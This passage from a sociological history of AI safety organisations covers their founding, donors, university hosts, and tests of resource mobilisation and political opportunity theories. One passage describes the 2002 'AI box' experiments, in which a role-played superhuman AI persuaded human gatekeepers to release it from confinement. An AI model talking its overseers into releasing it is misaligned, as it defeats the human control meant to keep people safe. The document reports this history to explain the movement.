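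That fits the date of *Creating Friendly AI*, his book-length study of how to keep an AI benevolent while it improves itself. A draft appeared on 18 April 2001 and the first full version on 15 June. The researchers Campos and Schiff put the change much later, writing that the institute first tried to speed up AI and turned to its risks in 2005. Both dates are defensible because the institute's concern with danger developed in stages.

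| Date | Document or activity | Its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | *The Plan to Singularity* | To build self-improving AI before nanotechnology could cause extinction |
| April to June 2001 | *Creating Friendly AI* | To design an AI that would stay benevolent |
| July 2001 | The Flare programming language | To make it easier to build AI |
| March and July 2002 | Two "AI box" experiments | To test whether people could keep a superhuman AI confined |
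| May 2004 | *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* | To work out what goals an AI should have |
| 2005 | Talks at Stanford University and elsewhere | To explain AI and risks to human existence to outsiders |

The AI box experiments show how Yudkowsky's attitude to danger had changed by 2002. He played an AI confined to a computer, and a volunteer played the "gatekeeper" who could let it out. If a superhuman AI could talk its way out, confinement would not protect people, and its makers would have to get its goals right beforehand. Both gatekeepers, Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, released the AI. The experiments were an attempt to persuade people that AI was dangerous, though two games with volunteers are weak evidence about real machines.

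The institute was still trying to build the AI itself. It launched Flare a month after publishing *Creating Friendly AI* and cancelled it only in 2003, when Yudkowsky was asking SL4 for programmers. Until then, its safety research was mainly about the machine it hoped to make. The 2005 lectures, and Yudkowsky's chapters for a book on global catastrophic risks around the same time, were addressed to people who might never build an AI. So 2001 is the better date for the start of the institute's safety research, and 2005 is a reasonable date for its turn towards warning outsiders about AI.

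The institute began as an AI project and became a safety organisation during its first few years, so fear of superintelligent AI cannot explain why it was founded.

### How the wider community passes on its ideas

Blogs later took over much of the lists' role. Yudkowsky's essays on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, beginning in 2006, attracted new readers interested in rationality and AI. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) examines how members of the community that grew from these and related circles developed and sustained it. The paper traces the community to the early 2000s and treats it as a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge.

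The work began in 2022. Ahmed, a specialist in technology and society, said in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that she and her colleagues started by looking at who received money from the FTX Future Fund, the short-lived foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. They also looked at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism. They describe their paper as an analysis of the community's landscape. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls it an ethnography and mentions observation of forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Ahmed has also mentioned interviews, but some or all of them may be from another project. A seminar notice from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, distinguishes the research on the community's culture from a second collaboration, on how alignment researchers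 work.

Ahmed and colleagues found four main ways in which the community developed its ideas and passed them on:

- Online community-building brings in newcomers through web forums and career advice. 80,000 Hours, for example, lists jobs by cause and ranks problems by their importance, how neglected they are and how easily people can make progress on them.
- AI forecasting produces predictions about future systems and their effects.
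- Research papers turn the community's concerns into technical problems. Members often post work on forums without peer review, and others build on it quickly.
- Prize competitions reward people for working on questions that the organisers choose.

Members then take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which keeps the community's voice in public debate. Ahmed told Overthink that most recruits she had noticed came from computing, engineering, mathematics and statistics, with some from philosophy and physics, and that many had read the same few books. The community, like the email lists, offered companionship as well as arguments, and she also met people who wore clothing with effective altruist logos but said they just liked the community and did not consider themselves effective altruists.

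The study started from the grants of a donor committed to effective altruism, which probably influenced its picture of the field. Such a search will find many effective altruists and much well-funded work, but it can more easily miss unfunded campaigners. Ahmed observed that people who want to halt AI development were not particularly well funded, so starting from grants would tend to understate their part in the community.

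The paper was also reviewed in an unusual way. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, and Jenna Burrell, one of the issue's editors, said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the contributors had reviewed each other's papers. Many of the contributors were critics of the AI industry. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, defended the arrangement, saying that earlier reviewers had objected to some of the papers as too negative or too general about the people they described, although the papers rested on historical and sociological evidence. Reviewers who share an author's outlook are less likely to question how the author has drawn the boundaries of a community, though this does not make the findings wrong.

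Outside the special issue, direct criticism has been mild. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* praises the study's description of the community but criticises it for setting no minimum standards for research, which the study did not attempt to do. Frazier approvingly quotes the study's claim about the dispersal of members but emphasises how varied they are. He points to effective altruist groups around the world and to law professors, journalists and biologists with similar worries, and thinks this variety protects the community from the charge of being insular. Ahmed believes the community is less interdisciplinary than people suppose.

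Frazier and Ahmed are partly describing different groups. Frazier includes people who share some of the concerns without calling themselves members, whereas Ahmed focuses on people who use the same forums, read the same books and apply to the same funders. Ahmed's narrower group is more relevant to who founds organisations, because founders need colleagues who will do more than agree with them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* also describes a separate intellectual world, which escaped some of academia's burdens and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

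The study describes the community of the early 2020s, more than twenty years after the Extropian circle produced the institute, so it is not evidence of what happened in 2000. But two of its four mechanisms have close counterparts there. SL4 was an online forum, and *Creating Friendly AI* was a long research paper that its author published without going through a journal. Both kinds of work cost little, while the other two mechanisms, career services and prizes, require steady funding, which the institute had little of while it remained in Atlanta.

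## Why donors and universities concentrated early organisations in a few cities

Two committed donors and a mailing list were enough to start the Singularity Institute, but an organisation needs a larger and steadier income to hire and keep staff. Resource mobilisation theory starts from this problem. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald (1977) objected to explaining movements mainly by their members' hardship or anger. They were willing to assume that every society contains enough discontent to support a movement, provided the movement is well organised and can draw on an established elite's resources.

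One of their examples was Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people. Many older Americans had needed help with medical bills for years, but they formed groups to lobby for it only after a bill had reached Congress. Even then, a lobbying body set up by the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, organised them.

McCarthy and Zald called the people who supply an organisation with resources its constituents. "Conscience constituents" help without standing to gain directly, as did white northerners who supported the civil rights movement in the American South. The theory predicts that more organisations will develop when such sympathisers have more money, however poor the intended beneficiaries are. Rich people have more to spare and fewer worries of their own, and a group of rich sympathisers gives an enterprising person a reason to start an organisation. McCarthy and Zald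 also expected organisations with larger incomes to employ more full-time professionals.

The idea of a conscience constituent fits AI awkwardly, because if advanced AI could kill everyone, a billionaire who pays for safety research is also protecting himself. The point about spare money still applies. Most people have little reason to pay for preventing a catastrophe, because they would benefit whether or not they contributed, and a small gift would change nothing. A very rich donor can fund a whole institute alone.

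McCarthy and Zald relied mainly on American cases, most of them left-wing. Their hypotheses are not about cities, so the prediction that organisations will cluster near donors and skilled staff is an extension of their theory. They also counted existing networks among the things a movement can use, so the theory overlaps with the personal-network explanation. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society describes two versions of the theory, one in which outside elites supply the money and leadership and another in which the grassroots supply their own. Early AI safety fits neither version neatly, because some of its wealthy sponsors were also founders.

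### From a $100,000 match to hundreds of millions

The sums available for AI safety grew more than a thousandfold in about twenty years.

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter of 2005–06 | Peter Thiel | Singularity Institute | $100,000, matching other people's gifts |
| January 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million |
| 2016 to 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Many organisations and researchers | About $330 million |
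| January 2024 to about the end of 2025 | Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy | Many organisations and researchers | More than $205 million |

Thiel's $100,000 would have paid Yudkowsky's Atlanta salary for five years. It was a large sum for the institute but far too little to build a field of research, and other donors were hard to persuade. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in its *Singularity Summit* (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

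Karnofsky told readers in his replies that he could not say the institute's chance of success was above any particular level, however low. He also preferred projects with some tangible result in the short or medium term, because people could find out sooner whether the projects' assumptions were wrong. In January 2012 he confirmed that he had not changed his mind. The institute had at first implied that it had no room for more funding. Its representatives later implied that it did, but showed no interest in giving him the details.

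A sympathetic adviser with access to donors still had to believe that the organisation could turn money into results, which is hard to show when the danger is decades away.

Karnofsky went on to run Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell and mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy began a programme on AI risk in 2016 and quickly became the field's main funder. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, put its grants to the field at $330 million by 2023. It supported MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, but Campos and Schiff associate Karnofsky with a different outlook from those organisations'. He and his allies expected AI to improve gradually and thought researchers could learn to make it safe as it did.

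The $330 million averages between $40 million and $50 million a year. The latest figure is from Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. It reported that Coefficient Giving had given over $205 million since January 2024 to groups and researchers working on the arrival of transformative AI. That is roughly $100 million a year, more than twice the earlier rate, though the two totals may not cover the same kinds of grant.

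Few other donors have operated on this scale. One recipient, the Future of Life Institute, became a large funder itself after receiving cryptocurrency worth about $666 million in 2021. The FTX Future Fund might have become another, but it collapsed with Sam Bankman-Fried's business in 2022. Campos and Schiff cite the scandal as evidence that a movement is vulnerable when it relies on a few rich people.

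### What Oxford, Cambridge and Boston supplied

Where donors lived explains little about where the organisations started. Jaan Tallinn is Estonian, but neither of the organisations he co-founded began in Estonia. Donors could send money anywhere, but the early British and Boston organisations formed around academics whose posts, colleagues and reputations were already tied to universities there.

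Nick Bostrom already held a research fellowship at Oxford when a 2005 gift from James Martin, a well-known writer on computers, made it possible to set up the Future of Humanity Institute there. The university could then offer salaried research posts, which a small charity would have struggled to match, and Bostrom's colleagues could present themselves to officials and journalists as Oxford researchers.

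The Oxford name mattered because the subject had little standing. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed work on aligning AI as "very fringe". Bostrom and members of MIRI had discussed similar ideas on mailing lists for more than a decade before he published *Superintelligence* in 2014. According to Campos and Schiff, the book drew largely on ideas from the two institutes and did much to make AI risk better known. Bostrom's post at Oxford probably helped him get a hearing that Yudkowsky, who had no degree or university post, had not received for much the same ideas. The book also benefited from Bostrom's training as a philosopher and from setting the argument out at length.

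The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had three founders. Huw Price, a professor of philosophy at Cambridge, could make the case for the centre within the university. Martin Rees, an astronomer, was a former president of the Royal Society and a member of the House of Lords, so he already knew many of the scientists and politicians the centre wanted to reach. Jaan Tallinn provided start-up money. In September 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*, the centre and the Future of Life Institute held a policy workshop at Harvard for officials and scholars from the United States and Europe. The centre was then two or three years old, and a group without a university behind it would probably have found it harder to arrange those invitations.

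The Future of Life Institute depended on several universities without being part of any. Max Tegmark taught physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Meia Chita-Tegmark was at Tufts University, and Viktoriya Krakovna was studying for a doctorate at Harvard. A fourth founder, Anthony Aguirre, taught physics in California. Their universities supported them while they built the institute in their own time, and so subsidised it without having to approve it. The Boston area also supplied speakers. The panel at MIT in May 2014 included the Harvard geneticist George Church and the MIT physicist and Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek.

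Early organisations could begin in only a few places because few universities had a senior academic willing to risk their reputation on AI safety. Berkeley had Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, who founded its centre in 2016. Public money might have spread the work more widely, but Transformer notes that American federal agencies have had little interest in alignment research.

A host university can also withdraw its support. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. According to the institute, the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, barred it from hiring and fundraising starting in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. This is one side of a dispute, but a lack of willing donors is an unlikely cause of the closure, since Open Philanthropy had helped sustain the institute and was spending more on the field than ever. The Singularity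 Institute had no host university, so it could move across the country in 2005 without needing one's approval.

After the first organisations formed, the way donors chose new ones tended to keep the field in the same places. Campos and Schiff note that early funders had no specialised degrees or established university programmes to help them judge applicants. Recommendations from people they knew were a natural substitute. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been hiring, told Transformer that he had to vet strangers from the internet but found it much easier to hire people he already knew. When funders and employers both work this way, newcomers have good reason to move near existing researchers, and the next organisation is likely to start there too. Transformer describes funders and researchers living and working in the same few buildings, mainly in London and the San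 Francisco Bay Area.

### Did the money come first?

Organisations and donors may appear together because donors create organisations, or because donors find existing organisations and help them grow. The order of events helps distinguish these explanations.

| Organisation | Founding | First large gift | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | July 2000 | Thiel's matching gift, winter of 2005–06 | Gift more than five years later |
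| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Martin's gift to Oxford, 2005 | Gift made the founding possible |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 2012 or 2013 | Start-up money from Tallinn, a co-founder | Together |
| Future of Life Institute | March 2014 | Musk's $10 million, January 2015 | Gift ten months later |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2016 | $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy | Together |
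| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | 2019 | $55 million from Open Philanthropy | Together |

The reverse explanation fits the Singularity Institute and the Future of Life Institute well, because Thiel and Musk each gave to an organisation that other people had started. Musk attended the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico in the first week of January 2015, and by 22 January the institute was inviting researchers to apply for a share of his money. The institute's founders had first shown that they could bring well-known AI researchers together.

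At Oxford, Nick Bostrom might have gone on writing about the subject without James Martin's money, but he would probably have had no institute to direct.

Even the two organisations founded before they had large donors had some support from the start. Brian and Sabine Atkins paid for the Singularity Institute's first years, and most of the Future of Life Institute's founders had university positions. So a founder needed only a modest amount of money or a job elsewhere. The personal-network explanation accounts for these early donors better than resource mobilisation theory does, because the Atkinses and Tallinn belonged to the founding circles and helped create the organisations they funded.

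After 2015, funding began to come before some organisations opened. Open Philanthropy offered millions of dollars in advance for the centres at Berkeley and at Georgetown University in Washington. Campos and Schiff credit its money with enabling a variety of new organisations. Large gifts also strengthened places that were already prominent. In July 2015, the Future of Life Institute distributed the first of Musk's money to recipients including researchers at Berkeley, Oxford and MIT.

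The table is biased because it includes only organisations that found enough support to leave a record. Someone in Toronto or Bangalore may have proposed a similar institute in 2005 and given up because they couldn't find a donor. If there were many such people, money mattered more than the table suggests.

### Have patrons made the movement moderate?

Sociologists have long suspected that rich patrons steer movements towards professional organisations and moderate demands. The best-known evidence is a 1986 study of the American black movement, in which Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert found that elite money went mostly to moderate groups. *Soc 924*, an annotated reading list on social movements from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, summarises the study. It also includes a 2016 review by Catherine Corrigall-Brown, who wrote that funders can channel movements into less contentious action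 and more bureaucratic forms.

Patrons could make a movement more moderate in two ways. They might choose groups that are already moderate, which changes the balance of the movement without changing any one group. Or they might change the groups they fund, as leaders come to avoid anything that could lose them the next grant. Only the second way steers an organisation away from what its founders wanted.

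Campos and Schiff describe an AI safety sector much like the one the theory would predict. It is small and elite, and it has treated AI risk mainly as a technical problem. They contrast this with animal welfare, where an ordinary supporter can eat less meat or join a demonstration. Most of the public can't contribute to AI safety if the main task is advanced computer science research.

People in the sector also have unusually close ties to the companies whose products worry them. Yudkowsky introduced two founders of the AI company DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Thiel, who became its first investor. Two prominent safety researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, attended the dinner at which OpenAI took shape, and each later led its safety team. Amodei then left to co-found Anthropic, a competitor. Campos and Schiff compare these ties to close friendships between environmental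 activists and oil executives, and warn that the ties may discourage funders from supporting work that AI companies would find too hostile.

The dispute over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI shows how hard it is to judge such ties. Critics within the field think the grant helped the company succeed and so brought dangerous AI closer. The grant's defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy more say over the company's approach to safety. Both arguments depend on what would have happened without the grant, which nobody can observe.

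These ties also gave the movement access to AI executives. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of the leading AI companies signed it, and Campos and Schiff attribute much of the news coverage to those signatures. A group that had spent years denouncing those executives would have had more trouble getting them to sign.

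However, the movement's technical and elite character predated its large donors. Yudkowsky aimed his plan of 2000 at programmers and internet tycoons, and Campos and Schiff trace the technical focus partly to the movement's origins among intellectuals and researchers. Thiel and Open Philanthropy may have reinforced the founders' existing preferences. Thiel, Musk and Open Philanthropy all began giving before any of the protest groups existed, so donors did not turn to professional organisations to avoid protesters.

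Two large recipients, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, became more radical as they grew richer, which is difficult to reconcile with the claim that patronage makes demands moderate. MIRI took money from Thiel, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, and now wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute took Musk's $10 million, called for a six-month pause in 2023, and in October 2025 published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

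Both organisations still kept a professional form, employing specialists and relying on publications, open letters and meetings with officials, as McCarthy and Zald would expect of organisations with large incomes. The Future of Life Institute may have been freer than most to take a radical position, because after its 2021 windfall it no longer had to please a regular donor. An organisation that must apply to Coefficient Giving every year or two has less freedom. Even so, dependent organisations sometimes criticise their funders. Transformer published a long criticism of the field's insularity, including its own main funder's part in it.

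PauseAI says it has received less than $600,000 since it began in 2023 and has used the money to build a presence in more than 15 countries. Coefficient Giving spends that much on AI about every two days. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because Coefficient Giving supports hundreds of researchers and PauseAI's total excludes PauseAI US, a separate organisation. But PauseAI also says that ControlAI, a professional advocacy group with similar concerns, has roughly ten times its budget.

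Donors may have rejected PauseAI for being too radical, which would explain this difference, but there are several other possible explanations. Some potential supporters doubt that PauseAI can affect the companies that matter most, because it has no chapter of its own in the United States or China. Others dislike the conduct of PauseAI US, which shares its name.

PauseAI relies on volunteers but needs money to keep its paid staff. In 2026 its leaders warned that they had enough to operate only until October. A donation then gave them about two more months. If the money ran out, they planned to return to being run by volunteers, without paid staff. A director of the Australian chapter said that it would continue regardless, because it did not depend on the central organisation's funds.

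## What political opportunities explain and what they do not

Donors and universities explain much of where AI safety work began, but an advocacy organisation also needs officials who will listen. Political opportunity theory predicts that new organisations will appear where and when governments start writing rules or holding talks. The early organisations fit this prediction badly. Some later ones fit it better, though how well depends on what counts as an opportunity.

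### Protest in partly open cities

Eisinger (1972), in *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities*, asked whether people protest most where government shuts them out or where it has started to let them in. Eisinger thought protest might come from impatience, in which case it would be most common in cities that are neither very closed nor very open, where some demands succeed but progress is slower than people hoped. People in a very closed city expect repression or failure, and people in a very open one can get what they want by asking. If protest came from frustration instead, the most closed cities would have the most of it.

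Eisinger randomly sampled 56 cities of 100,000 to one million people, but had to drop 13 because their newspapers were not on microfilm. Assistants read a daily paper from each of the other 43 for May to October 1968 and found 120 protests against local government. He left out riots, campus protests and demonstrations against the war.

Elected mayors have to please voters, so Eisinger treated cities with mayors as more open than cities run by an appointed manager. Eleven of the 17 mayoral cities had three or more protests, compared with eight of the 26 manager cities. Black residents also protested more where their share of council seats was closer to their share of the population. Other results linked protest to less open cities. Protest was more common in cities with high crime, which Eisinger took as a sign that the government could not cope, and in cities where fewer people had managerial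 jobs, which suggested that a small group held the skills and status needed for influence. He concluded that protest was most likely in cities that were open in some respects and closed in others.

Three features of city government together explained just 17% of the variation in protest, and Eisinger wrote that political opportunities played "only one small part". His explanation depends on cities opening up before people protest, but his data covered a single summer and autumn, so they could not show whether a partly open city was becoming more open, less open or staying the same.

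Eisinger's result suggests that AI protests are more likely in democracies whose leaders have acknowledged the danger but done little about it. Britain and the United States fit that description reasonably well in 2023. The result is less informative about institutes, because Eisinger counted protests and not the organisations behind them.

### Nuclear power in four democracies

*Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt, 1986) compared the movements against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. The four movements had similar aims, drew on similar kinds of people and faced similar alliances of industry and officials. Differences in what they did and achieved were therefore more likely to come from their countries' political systems.

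Kitschelt classified each political system by how open it was to new demands and how well the state could carry out its policies. He expected movements in open systems to work through official channels and movements in closed ones to turn to confrontation.

| Country | Openness to new demands | Capacity to carry out policy | Main strategy | Effect on nuclear policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Parties, elections and a referendum | Considerable change |
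| United States | Open | Weak | Lobbying, hearings and lawsuits | Delay and stalemate |
| France | Closed | Strong | Confrontation | Little change |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Confrontation, with some lawsuits | Delay and stalemate |

Kitschelt also distinguished changes in policy from new rights to be consulted and from pressure on the political system itself, which a movement might exert by giving rise to a new party. The student movements of the late 1960s partly supported his scheme, since they too had been more militant in France and West Germany than in Sweden or the United States. He considered the rival explanation that governments protect nuclear power where the rest of their energy industry is weak. It fitted France, but West Germany and Sweden retreated from a full commitment to nuclear power even though their energy industries were also weak.

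The classification is open to dispute, especially for West Germany. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* groups it with Sweden and Switzerland because German opponents could use the courts and the federal system to delay construction. Kitschelt treated independent courts mainly as a limit on the state's capacity to carry out its policies. Opponents caused delays in both accounts, but whether West Germany was "open" depends on whether the courts are counted as access for opponents or as a limit on the state. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, studied 18 countries in the period before the Chernobyl accident and found that the opportunities that mattered varied with the movement's goal, so a country may be open to one demand and closed to another.

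All four countries had an anti-nuclear movement, so the differences between them cannot explain why such movements arose. Kitschelt acknowledged in a note that explaining the early conflicts would require facts about particular sites, such as whether a place already had polluting industry, how people were settled in the countryside, and whether the local community received payments. For AI safety, the equivalent facts are also local, such as who knew whom and who was willing to pay.

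His scheme is more useful for explaining tactics, but it has limits there too. The United States has both professional lobbyists on AI safety and Stop AI, which favours civil resistance such as blocking doors. Both face the same national institutions, so those institutions cannot explain why their tactics differ.

### McAdam's model and how to measure it

In a 1982 book on the American civil rights movement, the sociologist Doug McAdam looked at changes over time rather than differences between places. The cotton economy collapsed, many black southerners moved away, and black voters became important to the Democratic Party. Lynchings became less common, and as a world power the United States had more reason to care how its treatment of black citizens looked abroad. These changes made organising safer and some officials more willing to respond.

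Opportunities were only one part of what scholars call the political process model. People also need existing organisations and networks through which to act, and a shared view that their situation is unjust and can change. McAdam later proposed a short list of the opportunities themselves, which Goodwin and Jasper (1999), in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, quote:

- how open or closed political institutions are;
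- how stable the alliances among elites are;
- whether the movement has allies among the elite;
- how able and inclined the state is to use repression.

State repression explains little about the origin of AI safety organisations. As Goodwin and Jasper point out, people with full citizenship rights can organise without waiting for the state to become less repressive. The founders of the Singularity Institute needed some money and a registration in Georgia, and no official tried to stop them.

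The other items are harder to measure. Meyer and Minkoff (2004), in *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, tested several versions of the theory on the civil rights movement from 1955 to 1985. They counted protests and new organisations separately, and used the budget of the federal Commission on Civil Rights as a measure of policy. They also distinguished real changes in access to power, such as voter registration, from signals that activists might read as encouragement, such as a mention of civil rights in the president's annual address to Congress. (Their summary of Eisinger describes his study as an explanation of riots, which he had deliberately excluded.)

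Conditions that encouraged protest did not always encourage people to found organisations.

| Condition | Protests | New organisations |
|---|---|---|
| A Democratic president | More, on weak evidence | More |
| A presidential election year | No clear effect | More |
| Media attention to routine civil rights activity | More, in one version of the analysis | More |
| Support for civil rights in the president's address | More, in one version of the analysis | Fewer |
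| Many protests in the previous year | No clear effect | Fewer, in one version of the analysis |

Meyer and Minkoff suggest that activists may see presidential attention as an opening that could soon close. Building an organisation takes time and money, so they protest with the resources they already have. On this reading, a sudden political opening could even reduce the number of new organisations for a while. An election is different because everyone knows its date years ahead, which gives organisers time to prepare.

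These results deserve caution because the fullest version of the signals analysis for new organisations used nine conditions to explain only 31 yearly totals. The distinction between protests and foundings is still useful for AI safety, because a march during a summit is not evidence that the summit caused anyone to start a new group.

### Can the concept fit any case?

Goodwin and Jasper argued that political opportunity theory faces a dilemma. If an opportunity is anything that helps people act together, every movement has had one by definition, and the theory explains nothing. If it is one of a short list of political conditions, the theory can be tested, but it often fails to explain particular movements. Scholars save the theory by adding conditions to suit each case. Goodwin and Jasper's most telling example is a study of American protest against President Reagan's policy in Central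 America, which counted his preoccupation with the region as an opportunity even though the protesters opposed his policies there.

Goodwin and Jasper also doubted that opportunities exist apart from people's beliefs about them. A bill in parliament matters to a campaigner who has heard of it and thinks it can be changed, but another may think it is a sham and ignore it. McAdam wanted to keep opportunities separate from perceptions so that scholars could study cases in which people missed a real chance or acted without one. Goodwin and Jasper replied that both kinds of case depend on how people interpret their situation.

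Sidney Tarrow, one of the theory's leading proponents, answered in *Regress and Progress in the Study of Contentious Politics* that Goodwin and Jasper had attacked a caricature and tried to defeat a rival school when they could have combined its ideas with others. Other defenders conceded more. The sociologist Ruud Koopmans acknowledged that the same condition, such as repression or a left-wing government, sometimes has opposite effects in different studies, but he thought that using the concept more precisely would partly solve the problem. Meyer (2004), in *Protest and Political Opportunities*, also found mixed results and recommended separating the actors and outcomes that scholars had lumped together.

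Another reply was to test the theory with measures chosen in advance. In *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997*, Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone (2003) found evidence from fifty years of protest that divided government had created opportunities. This answers the charge that nobody can test the theory, but it does not show that the theory works for other movements. Scholars have tested it most often on the movement that inspired McAdam's version.

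*Are Protestors Opportunists?* includes a table that codes many movements for the presence or absence of four kinds of political opportunity. The American gay liberation movement of the late 1960s and early 1970s had all four. The California movement against abortion had none, and a note attributes its growth to a "moral shock" that led many people to join without being recruited. The American anti-nuclear movement of the early 1970s also had none. Jasper, a critic of political opportunity theory, coded that case himself, but the result still appears to conflict with Kitschelt's description of the United States as open. Both could be right, since a political system can be open for decades without becoming more open just before a movement begins.

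The history of AI safety illustrates Goodwin and Jasper's objection. In January 2000, three weeks after Yudkowsky posted his plan for an institute, President Clinton announced a national research programme on nanotechnology, the technology Yudkowsky then feared most. The Singularity Institute incorporated six months later. Someone determined to find a political opportunity could point to the announcement, even though the plan came first. Researchers can avoid this kind of reasoning only by deciding what counts as a political opportunity before they look at the dates.

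### A timing test

For this test, an opening is a dated public event through which a government or international body took up the dangers or regulation of AI, such as a treaty forum, a bill, a summit, a legislative hearing or the appointment of a sympathetic official. The general openness of a democracy does not count, because it does not change from one year to the next. An opening that came after an organisation was founded cannot have caused the founding, unless the founders knew it was coming. An earlier opening may also be unrelated to the founding, so the table includes any sign that the founders were responding to it.

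| Organisation and founding date | Nearest relevant opening | Did the opening come first? | Sign of a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, July 2000 | None found | No | None |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 | None found | No | None |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2012 or 2013 | None found before it | No | None |
| Future of Life Institute, March 2014 | UN agreement to discuss autonomous weapons, November 2013 | Yes | Weak |
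| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2019 | US National Security Commission on AI, created August 2018 | Yes | Strong |
| Encode, 2020? | California's ballot on algorithms in bail decisions, November 2020 | Already scheduled | Strong, but about bias |
| PauseAI, May 2023 | EU AI Act, proposed April 2021 | Yes | Some |
| ControlAI, 2023? | Bletchley summit, announced June 2023 | Unclear | Unclear |
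| CeSIA, 2024? | Summit in France, announced November 2023 | Probably | Unclear |
| Humans in Control, January 2026 | US presidential election, 2028 | Already scheduled | Strong |

No political opening preceded the foundings of 2000 and 2005. Yudkowsky's plan called for avoiding politicians, and the Oxford institute was founded after a donor's gift. Martin Rees, who co-founded the Cambridge centre, was a member of the House of Lords but held no government post with power over AI. He would count as an ally in office only under a looser test, and his support was part of the founders' own resources. Personal networks and money explain the founding of these three organisations better than politics does.

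The Future of Life Institute was founded four months after the UN decision on autonomous weapons, but nothing suggests that the decision prompted its founding. The timing is weak evidence of a link, because the institute opened with a panel on future technology in general and did not publish its letter on autonomous weapons until July 2015.

The case for political opportunity is stronger from 2018 onwards. Congress created a commission to study AI and national security, and within months a centre opened in Washington to advise policymakers on such questions. Its first director, Jason Matheny, also served on the commission. But money is a competing explanation, because a gift from Open Philanthropy made the centre possible. Officials' growing interest probably helps explain why its founders put it in Washington.

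Sneha Revanur founded Encode to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic assessments of defendants. The measure was a clear political opportunity because voters would decide it on a known date. It explains how Encode came to exist, but it concerned unfair treatment by existing systems, so it does not explain why people began to organise against catastrophic risk, which Encode worked on later.

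The European Union's AI Act is the strictest test of whether bills lead people to found organisations, because a detailed bill existed for more than three years before the law came into force in August 2024. If bills have this effect, new AI safety groups should have appeared in Brussels from 2021, but none of the eighteen organisations in this history's main list began there. The Existential Risk Observatory started in the neighbouring Netherlands, possibly in 2021, but it is unclear whether its founding was linked to the Act. Existing organisations did respond to the bill. The Future of Life Institute, for example, lobbied for it to cover general-purpose AI models, which the Commission's original proposal had largely left out.

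PauseAI held its first protest in Brussels while the European Parliament was considering the Act, which probably influenced where the group went. The Act explains less well when the group was founded, because it had been proposed two years earlier and the public shocks of 2023 came much closer to the founding.

The American hearings of 2023 followed a similar pattern, giving a national audience to people who already had organisations. On 16 May, a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about regulating AI. PauseAI began the same month in another country, so the hearing is unlikely to have caused it. In July the subcommittee heard from Stuart Russell, who had founded Berkeley's centre seven years earlier.

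PauseAI also predated the international summits at Bletchley in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. Its members used the summits as occasions for protest. ControlAI and CeSIA may have stronger links to the summits, but their founding dates are too uncertain to tell which came first.

Passing the test is also weaker evidence for later organisations. An official opening on the dangers of AI would have been remarkable in 2000 or 2005, but by 2024 there was a summit, bill or hearing every few months, so almost any new organisation would have been founded soon after one. The empty entries for the early organisations are therefore stronger evidence against the theory than the later entries are for it.

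Some openings that came before new groups were partly the result of advocacy by older ones. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, notes that the European Commission appointed 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society to advise it on AI, and that the commissioner Margrethe Vestager indicated that future regulation would draw on their work. Experts had helped to shape the bill before it became an opportunity for anyone else.

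### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots fits opportunity theory better than any of the early AI safety organisations, because its founders knew which forum they wanted to reach. This was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty under which governments meet in Geneva to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm civilians indiscriminately.

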